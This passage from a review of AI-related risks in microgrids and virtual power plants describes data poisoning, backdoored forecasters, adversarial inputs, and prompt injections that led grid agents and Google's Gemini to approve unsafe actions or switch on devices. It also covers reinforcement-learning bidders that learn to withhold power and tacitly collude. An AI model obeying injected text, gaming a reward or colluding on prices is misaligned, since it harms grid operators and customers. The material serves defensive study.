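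The guarantee covers only the constraints in the linear model. A microgrid or neighbourhood network must also keep its voltages within limits, and a schedule that passes the DC test can still violate those limits.

The attack was crude. Agah and colleagues argue that operators might miss a 75% change because most values in the dataset were very small, but comparing the data with an independent demand record would probably expose it. They also adapted a method for attacking models in use instead of solving the full two-level problem, so a better-designed attack might need smaller changes. The experiment is stronger evidence about which design fails safely than about how much damage a real attacker would do.

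### Backdoors in DER forecasts

In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put backdoors into neural networks that forecast DER output for the next 24 hours. Conventional optimisers then used the forecasts to run simulated local networks of 13 to 123 nodes. In economic dispatch, which schedules storage and power purchases at the lowest cost, a clean forecaster led to costs 1.3% above those of a schedule with perfect information. With the backdoor triggered, the gap was 18.5%, and the share of voltages outside their limits rose from 0.066% to 0.278%. An older backdoor method, which aimed for a particular forecast error without considering its cost, produced a gap of 13.3%.

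Without the trigger, the poisoned forecaster's average error was 4–6% higher than a clean model's on the three larger networks and 16% higher on the smallest. Two anomaly detectors trained on clean data recognised the poisoned records no better than chance.

In one case, the triggered forecast overestimated solar power, so the batteries charged too little in advance. The network had to buy electricity at peak prices, and the operator had to interrupt car charging. When Chen and colleagues removed the option to interrupt charging, the solver could not find a schedule that met the limits.

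Chen and colleagues say the attacker has no access to the forecaster's design or training settings. In their procedure, however, the attacker's software trains the forecaster, with an extra term that rewards the desired response to the trigger. Such an attacker is closer to a dishonest model supplier than to an outsider who can only edit records. The attacker must also insert the trigger into live data later, which requires the same kind of access as false data injection.

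An attacker can also corrupt the rewards and recorded experience from which a reinforcement-learning policy learns. In an experiment by Gunn and colleagues, described in the 2024 review by Agah and colleagues, poisoning the training of a policy that sets energy prices could stall learning, lose money or raise peak demand. Outside the energy field, *SleeperNets* (2024) reports that poisoning less than 0.05% of the training data was enough to plant backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents.

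### Retraining on the controller's own actions

Operators retrain their models because customers buy cars, batteries and air conditioners. The new training data come from a grid that the controller has influenced. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this a model feedback loop, in which training data depend on decisions based on the model's earlier predictions.

Suppose a VPP has to hold a neighbourhood's peak at 60 MW, and demand would otherwise reach 100 MW. The VPP's demand model correctly forecasts 100 MW, the VPP cuts 40 MW, and the meters record 60 MW. If the operator retrains the model on that reading alone, it forecasts 60 MW the next time, the VPP does nothing and demand reaches 100 MW. Retraining on the new reading restores the correct forecast, and the cycle starts again. A longer training history would make these swings smaller.

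A weaker response produces a less obvious error. If the VPP cuts only half of the forecast excess, successive forecasts are 100, 80, 90 and 85 MW, eventually settling at 86.7 MW. The forecast then matches metered demand, so an accuracy check does not reveal the error. But the VPP cuts 13.3 MW, rather than the 20 MW it would cut if its forecast equalled the underlying demand.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a resting point performatively stable and prove that repeated retraining reaches one under certain conditions. Roughly, the data must not respond too strongly to the model. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) warns that outside idealised settings, repeated retraining can lead to complex behaviour that is hard to manage.

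If the operator logs every dispatch, it can add the 40 MW back to the meter reading and train on 100 MW. This is harder when the VPP influences customers through prices. *Online Feedback Optimization for Constrained Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2026) simulates a VPP in which each flexible load is the sum of a random baseline and a response to the price. A meter shows only the total, so an operator has to estimate how much of it the price caused.

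### Dishonest participants in federated learning

Load forecasting benefits from detailed household data that customers may not want to share. Federated learning is a way to train a common model without collecting those data, and Rahman and Moriano (2025), in *Electrical Load Forecasting over Multihop Smart Metering Networks with Federated Learning*, apply it to smart meters. Each home trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the new parameters. In the most common version, a server averages them:

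*W* = (1/*N*) Σ *W*ₖ

where *W*ₖ is the set of parameters from home *k* and *N* is the number of homes in that round. The server never sees the records, so it cannot check them. Plain averaging also puts no limit on any one home's influence. If nine homes send a value of 1 for some parameter and a tenth sends 11, the average is 2, double the honest value.

Telila, Senevirathne and colleagues (2025) simulated this kind of training in *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, using three years of real hourly readings from 19 homes in London, Ontario. Their models flagged days of unusual consumption, which the researchers had created artificially. The models did not control anything. With only honest participants, a neural network for time series was 91.6% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 72.5% when 10% of the homes (about two) were dishonest, and to 49.2% when 20%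 were. The dishonest homes altered their training data but did not exaggerate the parameters they sent back. When the alterations were slight, accuracy stayed at around 89%.

Central training was also vulnerable, but it took more poisoned data to reduce accuracy to a similar level. The federated model's accuracy dropped to 23.5% when the researchers altered 30% of the records from nine of the 19 homes, or about 14% of all the data. The centrally trained model's accuracy dropped to 22.4% when they altered 30% of all the data.

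A server can replace the average with a median, which stays at 1 in the ten-home example. It can also look for groups of suspicious updates, as Qureshi and colleagues proposed for federated load forecasting in work that the 2024 review covers. Both methods have difficulty when honest updates vary widely. Rahman and Moriano point out that data differ greatly between meters, so a filter that rejects unusual updates may reject those from the only home with an electric car.

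### Access, testing and retraining

An attacker who can edit the archive of training data needs access only once. In two years of hourly records, the hottest 5% of days amount to about 880 values, and according to *Delta-Influence* (2024), minor changes can be enough even when the training set is large. A participant in federated learning normally has lasting access. The threat is more doubtful when an attacker can only falsify live readings, because a training set may take a year or more to accumulate and the attacker may need access for a long time.

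Tests on held-out data, meaning records kept out of training, may reveal the damage if those records are clean. If the operator sets aside a random fifth of a poisoned archive, the hot-day values in it are also 20% too low, so a forecast of 80 MW looks correct. Clean records expose the error if the operator scores hot days separately instead of relying on the annual average. The damage that Agah, Li and Mohammadi measured in the penalty and repair designs would be obvious in almost any clean test. A backdoor would probably go undetected, because ordinary test data do not contain the trigger.

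Retraining repairs a model only if the poisoned records are no longer in the training set. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) tested the common case in which the defender has found only some of them, in experiments outside the energy field. Deleting those records and retraining from scratch removed 40.68% of the poison's effect, because the model relearned the trigger from the records that remained. The paper's own method, which modifies the trained model directly, removed 93.72%. *MUBox* (2025) tested several such "unlearning" methods with all the poisoned records known and found that success varied greatly with the type of attack. A forecaster that always trains on the latest two years of data can take two years to drop old poisoned records, and fresh data from a mild autumn will not correct its forecasts for heatwaves.

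### Protecting the training data

Provenance records show which device produced each reading, when and by what route it arrived, and who has changed it since. A digital signature made at the device reveals later edits. If an operator discovers that an intruder controlled a gateway from March to June, the operator can remove every reading that passed through the gateway in those months, which avoids the partial clean-up that Schoepf and Foster warn about. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) cites a provenance-based defence by Baracaldo and colleagues. But provenance, like encryption, does not help against sensor spoofing.

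Robust training reduces the influence of records that do not fit the overall pattern. This addresses a weakness in widely used load-forecasting models, which fail when attackers corrupt data on a large scale, according to *Forecasting* (2020). The method in *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) leaves small deviations alone and shrinks large ones. If its threshold is 100 MW, it adjusts a reading that is 400 MW above the model's estimate to 25 MW above it. On real, unattacked load data from New England, its average error was 4.10%, virtually the same as that of ordinary regression.

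Its simulated attacks altered randomly chosen records, which tend to stand out from accurate ones recorded in similar conditions. Robust training is likely to do worse against the hot-day attack, because the false records all agree with each other and an accurate reading from a heatwave could look like the outlier.

The operator can catch that attack with a clean reference set, a smaller collection of trusted records that are never used for training. Ideally, these come from meters that report by a separate route, such as those at a substation. The set has to include the rare conditions that matter, but it need not be large. One year contains about 18 days in the hottest 5%. If forecast errors on such days are independent and have a standard deviation of 4%, their average over 18 days has a standard error of about 0.9%, so a 20% bias would be easy to detect. The operator has to keep the set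 up to date to avoid mistaking the effect of new air conditioners and car chargers for poisoning.

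## Manipulating a trained model: crafted inputs, injected instructions and gamed rules

A forecaster trained on clean data and carefully tested can still produce harmful output, because an attacker may exploit the way the finished model works. The attacker can use crafted inputs (adversarial inputs) or, against a language-model agent, injected instructions (prompt injection). A third method is to game a rule by reporting something, true or false, that exploits how a controller pays or dispatches its customers. For example, a factory may waste power for two weeks so that its normal consumption later looks like a saving. Its meter readings are all accurate, so checking the meter will not expose the scheme.

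### Crafted inputs and the gradient

False readings can mislead any controller, whether or not it uses AI. A trained model adds a further weakness, because it can be far more sensitive to certain combinations of small changes than its designers realise. Researchers write the search for such a combination as a bounded optimisation problem:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every input *i*

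Here *x* is the list of true inputs, *f* is the trained model and *y* is the right answer. The attacker adds the changes *δ* to make the error *L* as large as possible, and keeps each change within *ε* to avoid attention. Unlike data poisoning, a crafted input does not alter the model's parameters, and it takes effect at the next forecast.

Suppose a model forecasts a town's demand in megawatts as 60 + 8*T* − 3*S*, where *T* is temperature and *S* is sunshine, each in standard deviations from its average. The gradient, here (8, −3), lists how much the forecast changes per unit of each input. If an attacker can change each input by at most 0.1, they can raise the forecast most by following the signs of the gradient, increasing *T* by 0.1 and decreasing *S* by 0.1. This raises the forecast by 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 MW. Raising both inputs by 0.1 would add only 0.5 MW, because the two effects partly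 cancel.

Random errors in a model's inputs partly cancel out, and this protection matters more as the number of inputs grows. If 100 inputs each move the forecast by 1 MW per standard deviation, random errors of 0.1 standard deviations typically add up to about 1 MW. An attacker who chooses the sign of every error can make them add up to 10 MW.

A neural network's sensitivities vary from one input to another, so stronger attacks change the input in several small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. Calculating the exact gradient requires the model's parameters, but an attacker without them can estimate it from the model's outputs or train a substitute model. Digital Watch's *New cyberattack method poses major threat to smart grids, study finds* describes a simulated attack that did not need detailed knowledge of the grid. The attack targeted a neural network that predicts whether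 a 39-node transmission grid will remain stable, and cut its accuracy from 98.75% to 56%. The network only predicts instability, so the result does not show what would happen if a grid's controller relied on it.

### A price forecaster and a factory's schedule

Large forecast errors do not always lead to expensive decisions. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) simulated factories that save money by shifting production to hours when electricity is cheap. A neural network predicted the next day's German electricity prices from forecasts of demand, wind and solar output and from the previous day's prices. A conventional optimiser then scheduled production within each factory's limits on power, storage and speed of change. The simulated attacker had full access to the neural network and altered its inputs.

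Kortmann and Cramer compared two attacks. One pushed the price forecast as far as possible from its original values, in any direction. The other, called the mirror attack, pushed it towards an upside-down version of the day's price curve, so that expensive hours would look cheap. The first attack's forecast errors were two to three times as large, but the mirror attack cost the factories much more.

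A large forecast error can do less harm than a smaller one if it doesn't change the buyer's decision. For example, a factory has to buy 1 MWh in one of two hours, with true prices of €40 and €100. If an attacker adds €50 to both forecasts, each is wrong by €50, but the factory still buys in the first hour and pays €40. If the attacker changes the forecasts to €71 and €69, each is wrong by only €31, but the factory buys in the second hour and pays €60 more than necessary.

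The same holds for a whole day. If the factory must buy a fixed amount of energy *E*, adding *c* to every hourly price adds *cE* to the cost of every possible schedule, so the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest. Most of the factory models were also linear programs, whose best solution normally lies at a corner of the set of permitted schedules. In these models, a forecast error adds no cost until it is large enough to make a different corner look best.

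Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person could overlook changes of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation in the inputs. Within that limit, flexible scheduling kept about 90% of its financial advantage over running the factory at a constant rate. They also modelled four real types of electrolysis plant, with these results for the mirror attack in November 2024:

| Plant | Saving without an attack | Saving lost, small changes (0.1) | Saving lost, large changes (0.5) |
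|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 (4%) | €60,400 (75%) |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 (7%) | €8,000 (89%) |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 (6%) | €401,500 (132%) |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 (5%) | €785,500 (88%) |

With large changes, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore prices. However, such changes put visible jumps in the wind forecast, so an operator would have a good chance of noticing them. In summer, solar power makes midday prices so reliably low that the attack could not invert the price curve, and the factories still benefited from responding to prices even under the largest changes. In winter, the largest changes removed almost all of that benefit.

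The 90% figure is reassuring, but the mirror attack uses a simple rule of thumb. Kortmann and Cramer expect that an attack designed around the optimiser's sensitivities would raise costs more. Chen and colleagues' experiment with backdoors in DER forecasts supports this, because the backdoor did more damage when designed around the cost of the resulting schedule. However, a real attacker would rarely have the model's parameters, and attacks without them are generally weaker.

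### Load forecasts for restarting a grid

A false price forecast changes which schedule looks cheapest to the factory, but the factory can still carry it out, whereas a false load forecast can produce a plan that is physically impossible. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) studied this problem in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, using a simulated local grid recovering from a blackout. Faults had split a 123-node test network into four microgrids, which reconnected their customers in two to four stages. Neural networks forecast demand from the previous 72 hours of load and weather data, and a conventional optimiser used the forecasts to plan the stages.

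The attacker altered only the weather data, which utilities often get from outside suppliers over the internet. Operators' residual test for grid measurements does not cover such data. Chao and colleagues used the gradient to find the few weather values that mattered most. Changing eight values per forecast made three of the four microgrids fail a restoration stage. In the worst case, changing four values was enough to cause a failure, and 81% of the microgrid's demand went unserved. The other two failures left 22% and 1% unserved. A less selective attack changed 72 values and made only two microgrids fail.

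The failures came from how the microgrids shared power. Most inverters delivered a fixed output set by the plan, so the inverter that maintained the island's voltage and frequency had to cover any difference between forecast and actual demand. From the second stage onwards, the simulation also limited how much extra load that inverter could pick up at once, because a large step would pull the frequency too low. In the worst-hit microgrid, the plan allowed for 2,822 kW but actual demand was 2,844 kW, and this 22 kW gap made the stage fail. A 21 kW gap in the first stage had caused no trouble because the step limit did not yet apply.

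A gap of 22 kW is less than 1% of the load, and a forecast could easily be wrong by that much without an attack, particularly after a blackout. Chao and colleagues assumed that the forecasts were otherwise accurate, so their result reflects the plan's thin margins as much as the attack. A plan that can handle ordinary forecast errors would also handle this one. The researchers recommend letting the fixed-output inverters carry more of the load in the early stages, which leaves the balancing inverter with more spare capacity later.

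The attacked plan also reconnected customers in the same order as a plan based on unaltered forecasts, so an operator comparing the two sequences would have seen nothing wrong.

### A voltage controller before and after adversarial training

In both of those simulations, a conventional optimiser stood between the model and the equipment. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, tested a policy that directly set solar inverters, batteries, capacitor banks and voltage regulators once an hour on a simulated version of the same 123-node network. They used reinforcement learning to train the policy to estimate the long-term value of each possible action and take the one with the highest estimate.

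The attacker changed the voltage readings so that the policy would favour actions it normally rates worst. The attacker could shift each reading by up to 10% of nominal voltage, the same limit that Shereen and colleagues used. This limit is generous, because the network's permitted range is only 5% either side of nominal. The simulation had no bad-data detection, which might have caught some of the false readings.

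Without an attack, the policy left 650 voltages outside the permitted range over 1,200 simulated hours. A one-step gradient attack raised the count to 3,000, and a multi-step attack raised it to 5,437, or about 4.5 violations per hour. The multi-step attack did more damage with smaller changes, pushing 44% of the readings to the 10% limit, compared with 92% for the one-step attack. This again shows that the direction of a change can matter more than its size.

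Adversarial training is a defence in which the developer adds crafted inputs to the training process so that the model learns to act well despite them. Chung and Zhang trained one new policy against each attack, and then tested both policies against both attacks:

| Policy trained with | Reward without an attack | Violations, one-step attack | Violations, multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate readings only | −7.11 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
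| One-step attacks | −6.88 | 0 | 257 |
| Multi-step attacks | −6.73 | 0 | 0 |

Rewards closer to zero are better, so adversarial training slightly improved normal performance here. Chung and Zhang suggest that the crafted readings made the policy explore a wider range of conditions. The ordinary policy was also a weak baseline, since it broke the voltage limits 650 times without any attack. Adversarial training might have reduced normal performance compared with a better-trained ordinary policy.

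The protection had other drawbacks. Training took more computing, because each crafted input requires several extra gradient calculations. The policy trained on multi-step attacks also switched equipment about 40% more often under the one-step attack than under the multi-step attack (8.69 operations an hour compared with 6.24), and frequent switching wears out regulators and capacitor banks. The policy's reward was 26% worse under the multi-step attack than in normal operation, and 36% worse under the one-step attack, even though every voltage stayed within limits.

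Adversarial training seems to have a more direct drawback for forecasting models. Kortmann and Cramer cite studies by Tang and colleagues on solar power and by Heinrich and colleagues on wind power, both of which found that it made forecasts more robust but less accurate. An aggregator would have to work with less accurate forecasts every day, even if it was never attacked.

Adversarial training also protects only against the kinds of attack it includes. The policy trained on one-step attacks still allowed 257 violations under the stronger attack. Chung and Zhang's attacks altered voltage readings, so their results do not show how the policy would respond to a false battery charge reading or to changes larger than 10%.

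### Instructions hidden in an agent's data

An attacker can manipulate a language-model agent through ordinary text, without using gradients. The operator's request, the agent's standing instructions and any documents it retrieves all reach the model as one sequence of words, with no dependable boundary between the instructions it should follow and the material it should only read. Rojas and colleagues list outage reports, vendor manuals and grid codes among the texts involved in grid work, and an agent that uses them may read something an outsider wrote.

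*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes how an injected instruction could affect a control room. Someone tampers with a work order, adding an instruction for the agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The agent reads the order while dealing with a fault and sends a correctly formatted switching command. Software that checks only the command's format accepts it, although the action could overload other lines or cut off part of the network. Equipment descriptions, maintenance tickets and alarm comments could also carry such instructions.

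Rafy simulated 500 trials under attack, and 84.2% of the proposed actions were unsafe. Rafy had set a random generator to propose unsafe actions 84% of the time to test defences against them. The simulation contained no language model, so the figure does not measure how easily language models obey injected text.

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested agents built on Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which had to decide whether solar installations on a simulated 123-node network could export more power without raising voltages too far. False telemetry made unsafe requests look safe, but the agents could also read independent customer meters. Without an injected note, the agents usually consulted those meters, and none of their decisions caused a violation. Xia then added a note from the aggregator stating that verification was not required.

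Each model received 29 unsafe requests accompanied by the note. Haiku approved two in full without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all at the installations making the request instead of where the voltage would rise most. Opus approved none. Three failures in 87 decisions are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that injected text can contribute to harm without telling the agents to do anything dangerous. The note caused harm only because the telemetry was also false. When Xia wrote the checking procedure into the agents' instructions, none of the three models approved an unsafe request that came with the note. Xia also tested the agents with a runtime gate, a defence covered later.

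A persistent attacker can achieve more than one who leaves a single note. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) put teams of five language-model agents in charge of a simulated nuclear power plant. The attackers sent messages as outsiders, as impostors within the company, as suppliers issuing vendor advisories and through a compromised assistant, and could adapt their approach over up to ten messages. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 of these attacks against each of four leading models. Depending on the model, 13 to 18 of the attacks (8.7% to 12.1%) made the plant lose a critical safety function.

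A third of the attacks defeated at least one of the four models, but none defeated all four. Even so, having a second model check the first may not help, since Lee and colleagues found that adding a safety adviser or a set of filters made some models safer and others less safe. The plant was a simplified text-based simulation, so the rates do not transfer to a microgrid, but attacks could arrive through the same channels because microgrid operators also receive vendor advisories and revised procedures.

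Tests outside the energy field involve far more attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on a public competition (2026) in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models through outside content and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Even a 0.5% success rate offers little protection if an attacker can keep trying, because 139 independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. That many attempts should, however, be easy to spot in an operator's logs.

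Newer models resist malicious instructions typed directly into a chat much better than those that arrive through tools. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by OpenAI's automated tester, but failed more often when the attacks came through tools and outside content. An agent that manages DERs would receive most of its information through these channels.

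The closest example in a deployed product is an attack on Google's Gemini assistant that researchers demonstrated in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025). They placed instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, Gemini read the title, and later in the conversation it switched on the boiler through Google Home. The same method opened windows and turned on lights. The demonstration did not involve a VPP, but electric boilers are a kind of flexible load that VPPs enrol.

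Some developers filter text before it reaches the model. The home energy agent in *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) checks inputs against more than 50 patterns, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. It rejected every kind of malicious input its developers invented for testing. However, Rafy points out that text filters are sensitive to phrasing, and a person can word the same instruction in many other ways. The note in Xia's experiment would probably pass such a filter, because a statement that no check is required looks like ordinary business correspondence.

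### The customer baseline in demand response

Customers can also manipulate a controller with accurate data. Demand-response programmes pay customers for using less electricity than they would otherwise have used, which no meter can measure. The operator has to estimate it, and the estimate is called the customer baseline. A common method averages the customer's consumption at the same time of day on recent days without an event. The payment is then

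payment = price × (baseline − metered consumption)

Suppose a warehouse normally uses 500 kW between 5 and 7 p.m., and its baseline is its average use during those hours over the last ten days without an event. If it raises its use to 700 kW on those ten evenings, its baseline becomes 700 kW. When the operator calls an event, the warehouse goes back to its usual 500 kW. The formula credits it with a 200 kW reduction for two hours, or 400 kWh. At $0.50 per kilowatt-hour, it receives $200 for using no less power than normal.

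The extra 4,000 kWh used over ten evenings also costs the warehouse $400 at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. The warehouse therefore loses $200 if the operator calls only one event, breaks even after two and makes $200 after three. Event days do not count towards the average, so frequent events keep the baseline high without more wasted electricity.

A battery makes the scheme much cheaper. If the warehouse uses the extra 400 kWh each evening to charge a battery, and runs on that energy later, it pays only for the energy lost in the battery. At 10% losses and a constant electricity price, the ten evenings cost $40 instead of $400, and the first event already yields a profit of $160. VPP customers are likely to have batteries and software to schedule them. A VPP with 100 such warehouses would report a 20 MW reduction while demand on the grid stayed the same.

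The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has pursued companies for this kind of conduct. In 2007, Rumford Paper Company, a mill in Maine that normally generated much of its own electricity, cut back its generator and bought more power from the grid while the regional grid operator was setting its baseline. It then returned to normal operation and collected payments for reducing its demand. It settled with FERC in 2013, paying a $10 million penalty and returning about $2.8 million. FERC also sought a $5 million penalty from another Maine mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, which contested the case. Both mills exploited a fixed formula rather than an AI system.

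A learned baseline would be harder to manipulate in some ways. A model could compare the warehouse with similar buildings and allow for the weather, which would make ten unusual evenings stand out. But if it trained mainly on the warehouse's own meter readings, it would learn the inflated consumption as normal. The effect would be the same as data poisoning, except that every record would be accurate. A separate meter on the battery would help in either case by showing the battery charging when the grid is usually short of power.

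### False requests and false prices

Other dispatch rules depend on what customers say about their plans. An electric-car driver may tell the charging system when to start, when the car will leave and how much energy it needs. If the system charges the earliest departures first, a driver who is staying until nine can get priority by claiming to leave at six. *Benchmarking Cyberattack Detection in Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure with Benign User Updates* (2026) considers an attacker who alters many such requests at once to shift an aggregator's demand towards the peak.

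Because honest drivers also change their plans, the paper includes genuine changes to departure times and energy requests in its data, and a detector has to distinguish them from malicious ones. The paper builds on research by Jahangir and colleagues, who tested deep-learning detectors on records of real charging sessions. This work uses AI as the defence, and false requests could mislead a conventional scheduler as easily as a learned one.

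The attacks that Kortmann and Cramer simulated changed a factory's forecast but not the market price. False grid measurements can change the price too, because many wholesale markets set a separate price at each location, which depends on whether the lines leading there are full. Suppose power costs $30 per megawatt-hour at both ends of a line with spare capacity. If false readings make the line look full, the market software calculates that the far end must rely on a local generator that costs $50, and raises the price there to $50. A trader who had already agreed to buy 50 MW at that location for $30 could sell it for $50 and make $1,000 an hour.

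Kortmann and Cramer cite a 2025 review by Alsharif, Anagnostopoulos and Marnerides of research on this type of manipulation. The basic scheme requires no AI on either side, since it misleads a state estimator and conventional market software. But it could affect an AI controller that was not itself attacked. The price at the far end of the line would rise to $50, and a VPP there might discharge its batteries to relieve a shortage that did not exist. Checking the price signal would not help, because the market did publish that price.

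## Flawed decisions without an attacker

A controller can waste money or endanger a grid even when every reading is accurate and nobody is trying to mislead it. An automated decision is flawed, rather than unlucky, if it is unsafe or wasteful given what the controller's operator could have known at the time. Suppose a microgrid can earn $200 by selling its battery's energy this evening, but a power cut with an empty battery would cost the local clinic $10,000. On an ordinary evening, when the chance of a power cut is 0.5%, the average loss from selling is $50, so selling is a good decision even if the power then fails. If the weather service has issued a storm warning and the chance is 10%, the average loss is $1,000, so selling is a flawed decision even if the storm misses the town.

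The controller may never have received the warning. Its decision is still flawed, because the operator could have supplied the warning, but the remedy is to improve the data feed rather than the model.

### Conditions outside the training data

Distribution shift can cause the same hot-day error that an attacker could plant in a load forecaster's training data. Suppose the hottest day in the records reached 36 °C, with a peak load of 80 MW, and each further degree adds 2 MW. At 41 °C the load is 90 MW. A random forest averages the outcomes of similar past records, so it cannot forecast more than the highest load in its training data, 80 MW. A straight-line model would extend the trend and correctly forecast 90 MW, but it would forecast too much if most air conditioners were already running constantly at 38 °C. The records contain no days at 41 °C, so either model could be wrong.

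Software can detect weather outside the range of its training data by comparing the day's conditions with that range, but this check misses changes in how load responds to familiar weather. If 2,000 households install heat pumps that each draw 2 kW on a cold evening, load rises by 4 MW at a temperature that appears many times in the records. The change shows up only afterwards, in the forecast errors.

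Data centres are harder still to forecast. Stewart and colleagues point out that a data centre's consumption depends on how much computing users and AI systems demand, rather than on the weather or the time of day. Retraining a forecasting model that uses only the weather and the calendar does not help. The model needs another input, such as the data centre's own schedule. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the Texas grid operator already has a machine-learning tool for forecasting large flexible loads and battery charge, and argues that linear models fail to capture the complex patterns of modern grids. More flexible models can fit those patterns better, but only where the data cover them.

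A change in the network can cause errors in a controller as well as in a forecaster. Suppose a learned policy uses a battery to hold the voltage steady at the end of a street. In training, each extra megawatt raised the voltage by 1%, so the policy responds to a 2% drop by adding 2 MW. Then a storm damages a line, and the utility supplies the street by a longer route on which each megawatt raises the voltage by 2%. The same 2 MW now raises the voltage by 4%, to 2% above its target. The policy removes 2 MW, the voltage falls back to 2% below target, and the cycle repeats. All these voltages occurred in training, so a check on the range of inputs would not detect the problem.

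Measured failures of this kind in working microgrids or VPPs are hard to find, and results from related tasks vary widely. Hoque and colleagues' attack detector scored clearly lower on later recordings, while the *HomeLabGym* policy did almost as well in a real house as in simulation. But the house test was too short to include a change of season, so it is weak evidence that a controller would keep working well for years.

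### Rewards that leave something out

A learned policy can also do harm in familiar conditions, if the reward used in training omits a cost. Take a home battery that holds 10 kWh, and the reward

*R* = 0.20 × *E*

where *E* is the energy sold in the evening, in kilowatt-hours, and $0.20 is the difference between the evening price and the cost of recharging overnight. Suppose each kilowatt-hour also causes $0.08 of battery wear, and the household needs 5 kWh in reserve to get through a power cut. Without that reserve, a 1% chance of a power cut that costs the household $150 amounts to an average loss of $1.50.

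| Action | Reward in training | Battery wear | Average outage loss | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sell 5 kWh | $1.00 | $0.40 | $0 | $0.60 |
| Sell 10 kWh | $2.00 | $0.80 | $1.50 | −$0.30 |

The reward ranks the only harmful action first, so better training makes the policy choose it more reliably. Such a reward also leaves out the effect on neighbours' voltage. If ten houses on a street export power at once, they may push the voltage above its limit and force a neighbour's inverter to disconnect, which raises that neighbour's bill.

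A developer might add a $0.50 penalty for leaving less than 5 kWh in the battery. Selling everything would then score $1.50, more than the $1.00 for selling half. The penalty has to exceed $1.00 to make selling half score higher. On an evening when the margin is $2.00 per kilowatt-hour instead of $0.20, it has to exceed $10. A fixed limit that stops the battery at 5 kWh preserves the reserve at any price. But it can be too strict, since on that expensive evening the last 5 kWh would earn $10 and cost only $1.90 in wear and outage risk. A fixed limit is the safer choice when nobody can confidently estimate the cost of an outage.

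*AutoGrid AI* may be a mild example from simulation, because rewarding islanded operation could explain some of the learned policy's extra cost. Few experiments seem to leave battery wear or reserve out of the reward and measure the damage. Researchers have more closely studied bidders whose reward omits what customers pay, as it normally does, and counts only the bidder's own profit.

### Learned bidding and withheld power

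Many wholesale markets pay every seller the price of the most expensive offer they accept. Suppose a battery operator can supply 100 MW for an hour. If it offers all 100 MW, the price is $100 per megawatt-hour and it earns $10,000. If it offers only 60 MW, the market needs a gas plant that charges $200 per megawatt-hour, so the operator earns $12,000 and keeps 40 MWh to sell later. A program that learns by trial and error to maximize profit alone will tend to settle on the smaller offer, although nobody told it to withhold power.

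A seller in a strong position can do this alone, but tacit collusion takes several. They keep prices high without an agreement, typically because any seller that undercuts the others can expect them to retaliate. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested whether learning programs could develop tacit collusion by themselves. They simulated four generators on a seven-node grid, each with a bidding policy trained by reinforcement learning to increase its own profit. Each policy could use its own past bids, output and profits, and the prices across the grid, but not its rivals' bids.

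The researchers ran 100,000 market rounds in each of 18 settings, which differed in demand, generating costs and whether power lines had limited capacity. Prices were generally only modestly above the competitive level when line capacity was unlimited, but much further above it when capacity was limited. High prices don't prove collusion, because when a full line leaves customers with no alternative to a generator, it can charge more whatever its rivals do.

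Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore examined three of the settings with limited line capacity in more detail. They forced one generator to maximise its immediate profit and checked whether the others cut their bids in response and later raised them again. They repeated the training with almost no memory and very little weight on future profit. They also made the generators take turns switching to whichever bid was most profitable at the time, to see whether early gains gave way to lower profits. In both low-demand settings, rivals punished the generator that deviated and then returned to their earlier bids, as expected under tacit collusion. In the medium-demand setting there was no clear punishment, so limited line capacity is the more likely reason for the high prices.

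The result is suggestive but not conclusive, and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call for more research. Removing memory ended the punishment but did not consistently lower the bids, so limited line capacity probably explains part of the high prices in the low-demand settings too. Demand and costs never changed during a run, which makes stable patterns easier to learn. The training software could also evaluate each generator's bids using information about the whole market, which real competitors would not normally share. The effect of full lines may matter most for VPPs, since a congested neighbourhood may have only two or three sellers able to relieve the congestion.

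Some real competitors share a software supplier. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, studied large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market between April 2025 and February 2026. Most of these batteries use an autobidder, software that turns an owner's goals and limits into bids for an auction held every five minutes. Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic together operate two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known.

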